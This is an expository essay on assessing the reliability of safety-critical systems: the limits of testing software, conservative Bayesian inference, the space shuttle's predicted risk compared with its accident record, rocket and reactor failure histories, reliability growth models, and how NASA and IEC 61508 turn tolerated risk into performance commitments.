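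The tests also have to be independent. If the tester replays 30 pressure records 100 times each, the 3,000 tests provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound is about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when correlation can't be ruled out, a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence may lose confidence as more tests pass, because a long run of successes could also come from tests that resemble one another.

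The system must stay the same throughout a series of tests. Guarro (2014), in *Quantitative Launch and Space Transport Vehicle Reliability and Safety Requirements*, calculates that a rocket needs 114 successful launches in a row to show 98% reliability with 90% confidence. Few rockets fly that often without modification. The American Titan IV flew 39 times, but in two versions with different boosters and electronics. The main body of the second version never failed in 17 flights, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below 16%. Adding the first version's 22 flights would enlarge the sample, but with data from a different rocket.

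Finally, someone has to notice every failure. If the program shuts the process down, the plant's operators may never learn whether the shutdown was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. They also find that if a log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, assessors who try to use it cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

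### Butler and Finelli's argument

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the reliability that some software needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA start from a required failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. Software doesn't wear out, but some of the unpredictable inputs it receives trigger faults. Butler and Finelli assume that each input has the same small chance of causing a failure. This assumption favours testing, because a changing probability would take even more testing to measure.

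A system that fails once in a billion ten-hour missions has a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. To reliably distinguish this system from one ten times worse, testers would need to see about three failures, which would take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli then consider two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted trend lines to data from six programs in an earlier experiment and extended the lines to the required level. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

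The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and runs once a second. The chance that two fail together in a given hour is about 10⁻⁸ if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 10⁻² if they don't. To find the actual figure, engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together. That rate must itself be extremely low, so measuring it would again take thousands of years of testing.

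Experiments can show that program versions don't fail independently, but they can't confirm independence at this level. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A likely reason is that inputs that are hard for one programming team are often hard for another.

The argument is strongest for software that runs continuously, such as flight control. Butler and Finelli accept that a system with rare inputs could in theory pass a very strict test in reasonable time if each trial is quick. The shutdown program is closer to this case. If a simulated demand takes ten minutes, 3,000 of them take three weeks. But testing for a target of one failure in a million demands would take 57 years on the same equipment.

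### How far a clean run reaches

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Their first premise is that if engineers quantify the rest of a plant's risk, they must also show that the software meets its numerical target.

Their second premise is that the usual engineering remedies do little against the design faults that make software fail. A bridge designer can allow for twice the expected load, but software has no comparable measure of stress. A tiny change in its input can turn a correct result into a wrong one.

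The third is that debugging has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

That leaves the evidence from a period without failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives λ the density t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

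t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but we can be 95% confident only that it will get through the next 53.

The result depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which favours low failure rates, gives an even chance of a further failure-free run three times as long as the test. That factor of three makes little difference to someone who has tested for a thousand hours and needs a million.

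Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also work backwards. They ask what an observer must have believed before a test to give a system an even chance of running for a million hours after seeing it run for a thousand. In their examples, the observer already gave it a 46% to 50% chance before the test, so the test barely changed the observer's confidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

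An engineer may be able to justify a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000", but not a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only that statement. Like the robust analysis of the two-train system, it uses a set of priors. The set contains every prior consistent with the statement, and the method gives the result for the least favourable one.

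*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for automated vehicles and gives an example with a modest target, which would suit the shutdown program. In the example, the engineers aimed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and are 90% confident, before testing, that they achieved it. They want to be 95% confident that the probability is below 10⁻³.

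The worst prior puts all its weight on two values. The favourable 90% sits at exactly 10⁻⁴, the highest value the engineers' statement allows, so that clean tests support it as little as possible. The other 10% sits just above 10⁻³, where the program is bad enough to break the claim but as hard as possible to expose by testing. The odds that the program is good start at 9 to 1, and after n clean tests they are

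9 × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 830 tests. The 3/n bound requires 3,000, although "confidence" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two methods. If the engineers had been only 10% confident at the start, they would have needed about 5,700 tests. The method therefore requires fewer tests when the prior evidence is strong.

No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim below 10⁻⁴ here, because the engineers gave no reason to believe such a claim. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst-case prior depends on the quantity being assessed. The prior that minimises confidence in a bound differs from the one that maximises the expected failure probability, and an assessor who uses one in place of the other will be too optimistic.

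### When the software changes

If the supplier updates the program after it passes its 830 tests, those tests were, strictly, of a different program. A repair raises the same problem. Littlewood and Wright note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997) that assessors of such software commonly demand the removal of every known fault, so a failure during testing leads to a new version. The fix will probably help, but it could introduce a worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

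Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors often either keep all the old evidence or discard it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use part of it if they can say how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to the shutdown program after 830 failure-free tests of the old version.

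| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 240 |
| 80% | about 2,190 |

With a doubt of 1%, the update needs more than a quarter as many tests as the original did. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more tests than the original, because engineers had a 90% belief that the original met the target of 10⁻⁴ and have only a weaker, indirect reason to trust the update. If they can justify the same 90% belief about the update directly, 830 new tests are enough.

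A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. With 10,000 clean tests of the old version and the same 20% doubt, the update would need about 2,990 clean tests. The long record is evidence that the old version was almost perfect, and the worst prior combines an almost perfect old version with an update just above the limit.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues study an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. They assume 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its target in each season and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

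### Confidence from the design

Defenders of highly reliable software reply that nobody relies on tests alone. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler of NASA argue that engineers should build systems they can analyse, with few interacting parts and simple relations between the failures of those parts. If a program is small enough to check completely, its builders may have good reason to think it contains no dangerous fault.

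*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) adds that this confidence doesn't have to cover an aircraft type's whole service life at once. A type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful one may make tens of millions of flights in service. But a regulator initially needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Careful design and modest testing may provide that confidence, and the experience gained can then support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months.

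The initial confidence is hard to justify, and Littlewood and Strigini examine the usual grounds for it. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion would give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. That is far too weak to support a claim of 10⁻⁹, and it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, though nobody has a good measure of that resemblance. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Simplicity helps, but turning it into a probability would require statistics on many similar simple programs.

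Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much the remaining doubt matters. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's accident probability is at most 10⁻⁹ per demand, and that it is no worse than 10⁻³ if the safety argument is wrong. The probability of an accident on the next demand could then be as high as

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

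This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so lowering the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely reduce it. To reduce the risk, the assessor needs better grounds for believing the argument or some operating experience. The step-by-step approach supplies that experience, but the first passengers or neighbours bear the risk while it accumulates.

The alternative is to design the plant so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor originally required its protection software to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. As Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the software on that basis, and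 later tests representative of real demands supported the figure with high confidence. The plant's safety then depended more on the hardware system, and on the two systems not failing for the same reason.

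## Predicted risk compared with accident records

NASA couldn't fly the space shuttle thousands of times before putting a crew on board, so it had to rely on risk predictions. The shuttle flew 135 times, and two crews died. That record, along with those of older rockets and nuclear reactors, gives some idea of how far the predictions fell short.

### The shuttle's risk in hindsight

*NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* reports that Apollo's engineers used mathematical risk analysis but dropped it because the results were unacceptably pessimistic. NASA then designed the shuttle without it, assuming that good engineering would make the vehicle very safe. In 1982, soon after the first flights, an outside firm used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, another firm made more use of failure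 data and estimated the chance at about 1 in 35.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated the Space Shuttle's risk at key earlier flights by altering NASA's end-of-programme risk model to match the vehicle as it stood at each one, then rerunning it. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight in 1981 and 1 in 90 for one of the last.

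The risk stayed near 1 in 10 until the loss of *Challenger* on the 25th flight, because nobody had addressed the hazards that contributed most to it. After that, the risk changed in steps, and NASA's handbook gives the size of the main ones. The last column of the table shows the risk after each of these steps, starting from 1 in 10.

| Change | Effect on risk | Approximate risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
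| Booster redesign after *Challenger* | down 40% | 1 in 17 |
| Booster nose caps redesigned to shed less debris | down 53% | 1 in 35 |
| New process for applying foam to the fuel tank | up 80% | 1 in 20 |
| Vent holes in the foam | down by a factor of 2.2 | 1 in 43 |
| Inspection, repair and other changes after *Columbia* | down 35% | 1 in 67 |

Smaller improvements presumably account for the rest of the fall to 1 in 90.

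The risk changed in steps because a design keeps its faults until someone changes it, and NASA made its largest safety changes after an accident or near miss exposed a danger. The one large increase was unintended and came after NASA had to stop using Freon to apply the foam. From the 87th flight, the new process caused many more pieces of debris to hit the shuttle.

NASA's own models did not show this increase. A limited analysis in 1995 gave a risk of 1 in 131. A 1998 analysis, done after the foam had changed, gave 1 in 234, less than a tenth of the risk that Hamlin's method gives for that period. The 1998 analysis didn't integrate the vehicle's main elements, so it was poorly suited to identifying the risk of foam from one element striking another.

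Hamlin's figures are also estimates, and an earlier version of the study put the risk on the first flights at 1 in 9. The later model includes dangers discovered only by flying. Orr, whose analysis helped get software errors into the model, describes one such error that could have frozen all four primary computers during an emergency on the first flight. A crew found it in a simulator later that year. The model can't include faults that nobody found, which would make its figures too low. It may also overstate the risk from the two dangers that destroyed shuttles.

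The accident record is a rough check on the retrospective risk estimates. Over all 135 flights, they add up to about five expected losses, and two shuttles were lost. If the estimates were right, the chance of two losses or fewer would be about one in ten, so they may be somewhat high but are still compatible with the record. The record rules out the most optimistic early estimate of 1 in 10,000 per flight, which would make the chance of losing two or more shuttles about one in 11,000.

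### What a good model could have predicted

Only part of the risk of the first shuttle flights was unknowable when they flew, although John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager in 2011, said there was "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was (Pearlman, 2011, *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*).

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, tried to separate that part from the rest. They started with the retrospective model of the first flight, which gave a total risk of 1 in 12. They then supposed that neither accident had happened, and gave booster failure and debris strikes the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them at the end of the programme. The total fell to 1 in 42. A thorough analysis in 1981 might have produced roughly this figure, which is close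 to one firm's 1983 estimate of 1 in 35.

Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a risk analysis would have predicted, and before the shuttle program's 87th flight it was about three times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to risks that engineers knew about but underestimated, such as those from the O-rings and the foam.

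The ratio of 5 is the error that would have remained after good modelling. NASA had no full risk model of the shuttle until after the loss of *Columbia*, and the actual predictions were often much worse. The 1982 estimate was too low by a factor of 80 to 800.

The accidents alone could not establish a ratio of 5. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 50, the first 25 flights would still have had a 40% chance of at least one loss. The ratio depends on what investigators later learned about how the seals and foam behaved, and on the assumption that an analyst in 1981 would have got everything else right.

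### Early rockets

Rockets have failed often enough to allow a more direct comparison. Of 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, 390 failed. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues report that, across 19 launch systems, an average of 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

Benjamin and colleagues calculated the failure rates of three rocket families over successive runs of ten failures. The American Atlas had its tenth failure by its 19th launch, an initial failure rate of 53%. Nobody had made a risk model of these rockets, so they inferred the known risk from the lower failure rate that remained after the early faults were fixed.

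On this basis, the initial risk was about 3 times the known risk for Atlas, about 10 times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about twice for the American Delta. Delta's engineers started from the older Thor and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

NASA's handbook attributes the differences to how people built each system, and suggests that the ratio is higher when engineers work in a hurry with new technology under managers who put schedule before safety. This is plausible, and Soyuz and Delta fit it well. But those two programmes differed in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't show which factor mattered. The people who described each programme's culture also knew how its rockets had performed, which may have influenced their descriptions.

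The Delta figure also depends on where the count begins. Five of Thor's first ten launches failed, whereas Delta failed on its first launch and then succeeded 22 times in a row. Delta looks unusually safe from the start unless Thor's launches are counted as its early history, in which case it looks like other new rockets.

### Reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the prediction.

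The upper figure is unreliable because a count that stops soon after an accident exaggerates the rate. The lower figure is also uncertain. The study's rate implies 0.75 expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years and about a 4% chance of three or more. The prediction was probably too low, but a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted accidents runs from just under 1 to about 12.

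The comparison also applies a study of American reactors to the whole world, including a Soviet design that the study did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues regard only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators took actions that risk models of the time did not include. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. This suggests that the study's main fault was what it left out, although a single accident is very little evidence for that.

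In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) count five accidents because they count each of the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima separately. This raises the rate to one accident in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. They note that people dispute whether to count Fukushima three times and whether to count Chernobyl at all.

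To get more data, analysts can use accident precursors. They add up the conditional probabilities of core damage for all recorded precursors and divide by the number of reactor-years of operation. For example, ten precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a one in 100 chance of leading to core damage, would suggest a rate of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

By this method, the estimated risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, as operators refitted their plants and learned from the accident. It is now below one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, in line with the plants' own risk models. For 1969 to 1979, the US regulator estimated 2.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's prediction for the same kind of plant. Part of the difference may be because the estimate treated core damage at Three Mile Island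 as certain, although the stuck valve could have closed.

Analysts use today's models to calculate how dangerous each precursor was, so the agreement with those models is less reassuring than it looks. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the regulator's models did not cover 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. They also find large differences between regions. Even excluding Chernobyl, the historical rate for Eastern Europe is about five in 10,000 reactor-years, several times the recent American figure, so a worldwide average may not describe any actual plant well.

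### Reliability growth models

Engineers use reliability growth models to describe how a system improves as they find and remove its faults. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), American defence programmes use them to plan tests, estimate the reliability reached so far, and judge whether a system will meet its requirement before deployment.

The best-known model goes back to J. T. Duane, who studied aircraft equipment in the early 1960s. Duane plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell on a straight line. For a rocket, the equivalent rule gives the probability of failure on flight n as

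α × n^(−β)

where α is the probability of failure on the first flight and β measures how fast the rocket improves. In most improvement programmes β lies between 0.3 and 0.6. If α is 30% and β is 0.45, the failure probability is 11% on flight 10, 4% on flight 100 and 1.3% on flight 1,000. Making the rocket ten times safer takes 167 times as many flights.

Benjamin and colleagues fitted a different curve to the shuttle and the three rocket families, in which the risk halves about every 40 flights. In NASA's handbook, this curve levels off after about 125 flights. If both curves start at 30%, this one falls more slowly than Duane's at first, reaching 15% on flight 40, compared with 6% under Duane's rule. The two meet at around flight 125. If the curve didn't level off, the failure probability on flight 1,000 would be below one in 100 million, compared with 1.3% under Duane's rule. Nobody knows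 a new rocket's starting risk, so a few dozen flights can't reliably show which curve is right, and neither is a safe basis for claims about the distant future.

Both curves also fail to fit Hamlin's steps. The shuttle flew 25 times without becoming appreciably safer, because flying reduces risk only if engineers find and correct the faults that matter. A smooth curve can describe the average of many corrections, but it can't predict when the next one will come or whether a change will increase the risk.

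Reliability growth records from other industries give Benjamin and colleagues some further support. Some mechanical equipment in Duane's data was 12 times as likely to fail at first as it was later, and some US Army systems were six times as likely. Benjamin and colleagues halve these ratios, to about 6 and 3, to allow for better technology. But they based the halving on the shuttle's history, so the results are not fully independent of it.

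### A forecast for Falcon 9

*A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) uses a growth model to make a forecast that later flights could test. The rocket had flown successfully 18 times before breaking up on its 19th flight, probably because a faulty strut inside a fuel-system tank gave way. NASA wanted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a crew during ascent. With an escape system that saves the crew in 85% of rocket failures, the rocket would need to be 99.3% reliable to meet that limit.

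Everett and Dezfuli began with no opinion about the rocket's initial reliability and a prior for β that peaked at 0.45, partly because the shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV had improved at about that rate. After updating on the 19 flights, they expected 93.8% reliability on the next flight and 95% by the 40th. They put the chance that it would reach 99.3% by then at 6%. Even if every later launch succeeded, the estimate would not reach 99.3% until flight 129.

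The expected improvement came from the prior. The only failure was on the latest flight, so the flight record alone suggested that the rocket was getting slightly worse. Everett and Dezfuli reasonably attributed the timing to chance, but 19 flights provide little evidence about any trend.

The model allowed for Falcon 9 being reliable enough for an unbroken run of successes, but gave this a low probability. The rocket then flew more than 300 times before its next failure in flight, in July 2024, although one exploded on the pad during fuelling in 2016. SpaceX redesigned Falcon 9 several times and flew it far more often than the older vehicles used to set the model's prior, so those vehicles' rate of improvement was a poor guide to Falcon 9's.

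### Which record fits a new design

Anyone who applies these ratios to a new system has to choose which past systems to compare it with (the reference class). Before NASA's Artemis II mission around the Moon, reporters pressed officials to state the risk. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* quotes one official as saying she "wouldn't actually put a number on it". John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that new rockets had succeeded only half the time, but that he thought Artemis II was in a much better position. Scientific American took this to mean that the chance of the mission going exactly to plan was a little better than 50%.

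The 50% failure rate is for the first launches of 19 older systems, but this rocket had already flown successfully once, and its engines and boosters were derived from the shuttle's. Counting the first few launches of each older system would give a failure rate of 28%, and counting only rockets built from proven parts would probably give a lower one. The capsule also has an escape system, so a failed launch would not necessarily kill the crew. Each comparison is defensible, and the choice between them changes the estimated risk more than most refinements to a risk model would.

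A long record for one family of vehicles can also give a misleading estimate of risk. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* (2011) examines Centaur, an upper stage that flew on several American rockets. A simple average of its history overstates the risk of the last launches by a factor of more than 3. Some failures resulted from design changes made to improve the stage or fit it to a new rocket. The family's smooth reliability growth curve is an average of separate curves, one for each version. A new version may therefore be riskier than the family's latest flights suggest.

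The selection of systems is also biased. Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, because their method relies on events that revealed an underestimated risk. This excludes systems that had the same hidden faults but were lucky, as well as systems whose designers had found all the serious faults in advance. Leaving out the second group makes the ratios too high for well-designed systems.

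Records from many rockets, as well as the shuttle, provide strong evidence that new systems are more dangerous than mature ones, but the evidence for any particular multiplier is much weaker. NASA uses these multipliers to decide how much of the tolerated risk to set aside for dangers missing from a model. In its handbook, however, it presents them as an illustration of a way of thinking and accepts that other interpretations of the data may be equally valid.

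## Setting performance commitments

Failure records show how well equipment has performed, while a performance commitment is a promise about its future performance that a builder or operator has to pay to keep.

### Running the model backwards

Engineers can decide what performance to commit to by using the risk model in what Youngblood and Dezfuli call an "inverse mode". They fix the level of risk and work out what failure probabilities the system can tolerate.

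The two-train plant may have at most 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The reactor overheats once in ten years, so the protection system may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. To meet that limit, each train's failure probability, p, must be at most 0.0156. The updated mean of 0.014 is within this limit, but there is about a one in three chance that the true value exceeds it. If the operating company committed to 0.0156 and changed nothing, it might therefore be in breach from the first day.

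The company could instead change the plant so that the trains don't have to be as reliable. The table shows the highest tolerable p for each of several changes, and the chance that the true p exceeds that limit, given three failures in 200 tests. These figures treat every other input as exact.

| What the company relies on | Highest tolerable p | Chance that p is higher |
|---|---|---|
| The system as it is | 0.0156 | 35% |
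| A third identical train | 0.020 | 19% |
| Different crews, halving the common-cause share | 0.022 | 14% |
| Half as many overheating incidents | 0.027 | 6% |
| Different crews and half as many incidents | 0.035 | 1.5% |
| Staff who can drain the reactor by hand and fail one time in ten | 0.081 | close to zero |

The third train is probably the most expensive of these changes, and it helps least. The manual drain seems to help most, but only because of the assumed human error probability. If staff failed half the time, the highest tolerable p would be 0.027 instead of 0.081. By choosing the drain, the company would be relying on an untested claim about its staff instead of a claim about the trains that 200 tests support.

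Choosing one of the sufficient combinations is called allocation. For large systems, Youngblood and Dezfuli mention Top Event Prevention Analysis, which searches for the combinations that are best by some criterion. Adding redundancy increases cost and, on a spacecraft, mass, while lowering the failure probability of a single part may require more testing and stricter quality control.

### From a probability to a requirement

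A maintenance crew can make little use of an allocated probability until someone turns it into instructions. NASA distinguishes between allocated and derived lower-level requirements. An allocated requirement divides a quantity among the parts of a system without changing its units. For example, engineers might divide the permitted probability of losing the crew during an emergency escape among the motors that pull the capsule clear, steer it and discard the escape tower. A derived requirement expresses the same aim in other terms, such as a limit on the capsule's acceleration.

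If the two-train company chose a different crew for each train, it could allocate its permitted failure probability of 0.022 as 0.013 for the pump and 0.009 for the valve. It would also need a derived requirement that no technician may service both trains. An inspector can check the staffing requirement in an afternoon by reading the duty rosters, but checking the failure probabilities takes years of test results.

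The company must also decide where to measure performance. Youngblood and Dezfuli explain that some industries used to prescribe engineering practices and assume they would make equipment reliable. The practices were sometimes burdensome and didn't always work. In a performance-based approach, the company instead measures results at the highest level of the system where measurement is practical.

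For this plant, that level is the train. The whole protection system should fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which is too rare to measure. Each train might fail a test every few years, often enough to reveal a serious decline eventually. Measuring only the pumps would miss failures in how a pump and a valve work together. An audit of the paperwork alone would show that staff followed the procedures, but not whether the water flows.

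Testing the trains still reveals little about common-cause failures, so the company also needs the rule about crews. Youngblood and Dezfuli concede that purely performance-based schemes are very difficult to design, and they recommend combining measured results with prescribed practices. If the measures needed to support an allocation prove impractical, the engineers must choose another allocation.

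### How likely the promise is to fail

A company can miss any commitment it makes about an uncertain quantity, so it must decide how large a chance of missing it to accept. NASA (2011) set out a rule for setting commitments on this basis in the first edition of its risk management handbook. Analysts assign a probability distribution to each performance measure, such as cost, launch date or the probability of losing the crew. Managers state how large a chance of doing worse than promised they will tolerate. The performance commitment is the value that the project has exactly that chance of missing.

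If the two-train company tolerates a 10% chance of missing its commitment, it has to base that commitment on the value of p that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. That value is 0.024, which gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. This is the lowest rate the company can promise with its present system, and it is over the limit.

More evidence might help. If the trains passed their next 135 tests without a failure, there would be a 10% chance that p is above 0.0156. At 24 tests a year this would take more than five years, and on present evidence the trains have about a one in five chance of passing all 135.

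The current edition of the *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule but calls the result a "risk-normalized performance target". If a design can't meet a fixed limit at the stated tolerance, managers can drop the design, tolerate a larger chance of failure, or ask whoever set the limit to relax it. The two-train company could switch to a design with half as many overheating incidents, which has only a 6% chance of exceeding the limit.

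A stated tolerance shows the chance of breaching a limit, which a mean such as the 0.014 for the two trains does not show. It also allows a fair comparison of competing designs, because each design's figure is then equally likely to prove too optimistic. The acquirer and the provider use these figures, which are not yet binding, to negotiate the actual requirements.

### Several promises at once

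A project usually makes several commitments, and each adds to the chance that the project will miss at least one. NASA's first edition describes a hypothetical planetary mission carrying plutonium. The tolerated chance of missing the schedule is 3%, because the launch window closes after 55 months. The tolerated chance is 27% for exceeding the budget, 10% for missing the commitment on the amount of scientific data, and 15% for missing the commitment on the probability of contaminating the planet.

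Analysts set the commitments in that order, and each assumes that the project has met the earlier ones. This matters because late projects also tend to be expensive. The 27% comes from a NASA policy of budgeting for a 70% chance of meeting cost and schedule together, since 0.97 × 0.73 is about 0.71. The chance of meeting all four commitments is

0.97 × 0.73 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.54

The project has a nearly even chance of missing at least one commitment, though a manager who reads the four tolerances separately might think it fairly secure.

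The tolerances can also be adjusted. One of the four designs for this mission could not meet the requirement of six months of data at a 10% chance of failure, but could at 12%. The reviewers kept the design and showed the decision-maker both results. That seems reasonable for scientific data, since 10% was a round number to begin with. Adjusting the tolerance is more dangerous when the commitment concerns people's lives, because someone who wants a particular design to pass can usually find a tolerance that allows it.

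### Room for what the model omits

The distribution for p covers uncertainty about known failures. NASA sets aside part of the tolerated risk, as a safety performance margin, for accidents that the model omits or underestimates. It divides the total tolerated risk by a "safety performance factor", the ratio of total risk to modelled risk, and requires the modelled risk to stay below this limit.

NASA based its suggested factors on the accident histories of rockets and other systems. The lowest factor, 1, applies to a system that has operated at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off. The factor is about 2 for a new system built from proven technology under little time pressure, and about 10 for new technology developed in extreme haste.

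The limit for the two-train plant does not yet include such a margin. With a margin of a factor of 2, modelled accidents could take up only half of the limit, and p would have to be below 0.0086. On present evidence, there is about a 74% chance that p is too high to meet this requirement. Even with different crews and half as many overheating incidents, that chance would be 14%.

NASA compares the risk margin to the spare mass that spacecraft designers reserve in case the vehicle turns out heavier than planned. But designers choose a mass margin they are confident will be enough, whereas the risk margin is only a best estimate of the unmodelled risk. NASA considers that risk too uncertain to justify a high-confidence figure, so a system's actual unmodelled risk could easily exceed its margin.

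### A crewed launcher

NASA illustrates the whole calculation with a new crewed launcher that has a system for escaping during ascent. It begins with the safety threshold, the highest total risk to tolerate on the first flight. The shuttle's modelled risk before its first flight was about 0.02. NASA doubles this to allow for unmodelled risk, then multiplies it by 0.2 because a study of another rocket found that an escape system would save the crew in about 80% of ascent failures:

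0.02 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.008

The threshold is therefore one lost crew in 125 flights. Dividing this risk by the factor of 2 gives the requirement for modelled risk on the first flight, which is 0.004, or 1 in 250.

The requirement then becomes stricter as engineers improve the vehicle. From the history of earlier rockets, NASA expects modelled risk to halve over about 125 flights, by which time it assumes that engineers have also removed the significant unmodelled risks. The safety goal is therefore 0.002, or 1 in 500. After N flights, the requirement for modelled risk is

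0.004 × e^(−0.0055 N)

This gives 0.003 after 50 flights and 0.002 after 125.

NASA rightly offers these figures, like the multipliers behind them, only as an illustration. The example launcher uses significantly new technology under moderate time pressure, which in NASA's table fits a factor of about 3 better than the 2 used. A factor of 3 would raise the threshold to 0.012, but the requirement for modelled risk would stay at 0.004, because the calculation multiplies by the factor and then divides by it. The factor protects the crew only if someone sets the threshold independently of it. With the threshold fixed at 0.008, a factor of 3 would tighten the requirement to about 0.0027.

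The benefit of the escape system also looks too large. It works during ascent, but NASA attributes 23% of the shuttle's modelled risk to accidents in orbit and during the return to Earth. NASA calculates that including these accidents would raise the fraction of failures that kill the crew only from 0.2 to 0.24. If the escape system can't help in 23% of failures, however, the fraction is

0.23 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.38

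NASA adds three accident probabilities to get 23% of the total, but they come to 45%, which would make the fraction 0.56. The shuttle's record doesn't show that a threshold of 0.008 is achievable, though it may be, since a new capsule can be safer than the shuttle in orbit.

Small probabilities per flight also add up over a programme. If the tolerated total risk per flight fell steadily from 0.008 to 0.002 over 125 flights, a programme whose risk stayed at that limit would have about a 42% chance of losing at least one crew.

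### Safety integrity levels

Some industries use ready-made reliability levels so that each project doesn't have to derive its own. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. It uses one scale for systems that have to act no more than once a year and another for systems in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
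|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level by running the risk calculation backwards. The two-train system must not fail more than once in 1,000 demands, so it needs to meet level 3. Its current average failure probability is just inside that level, but there is a 35% chance that its true performance is only level 2.

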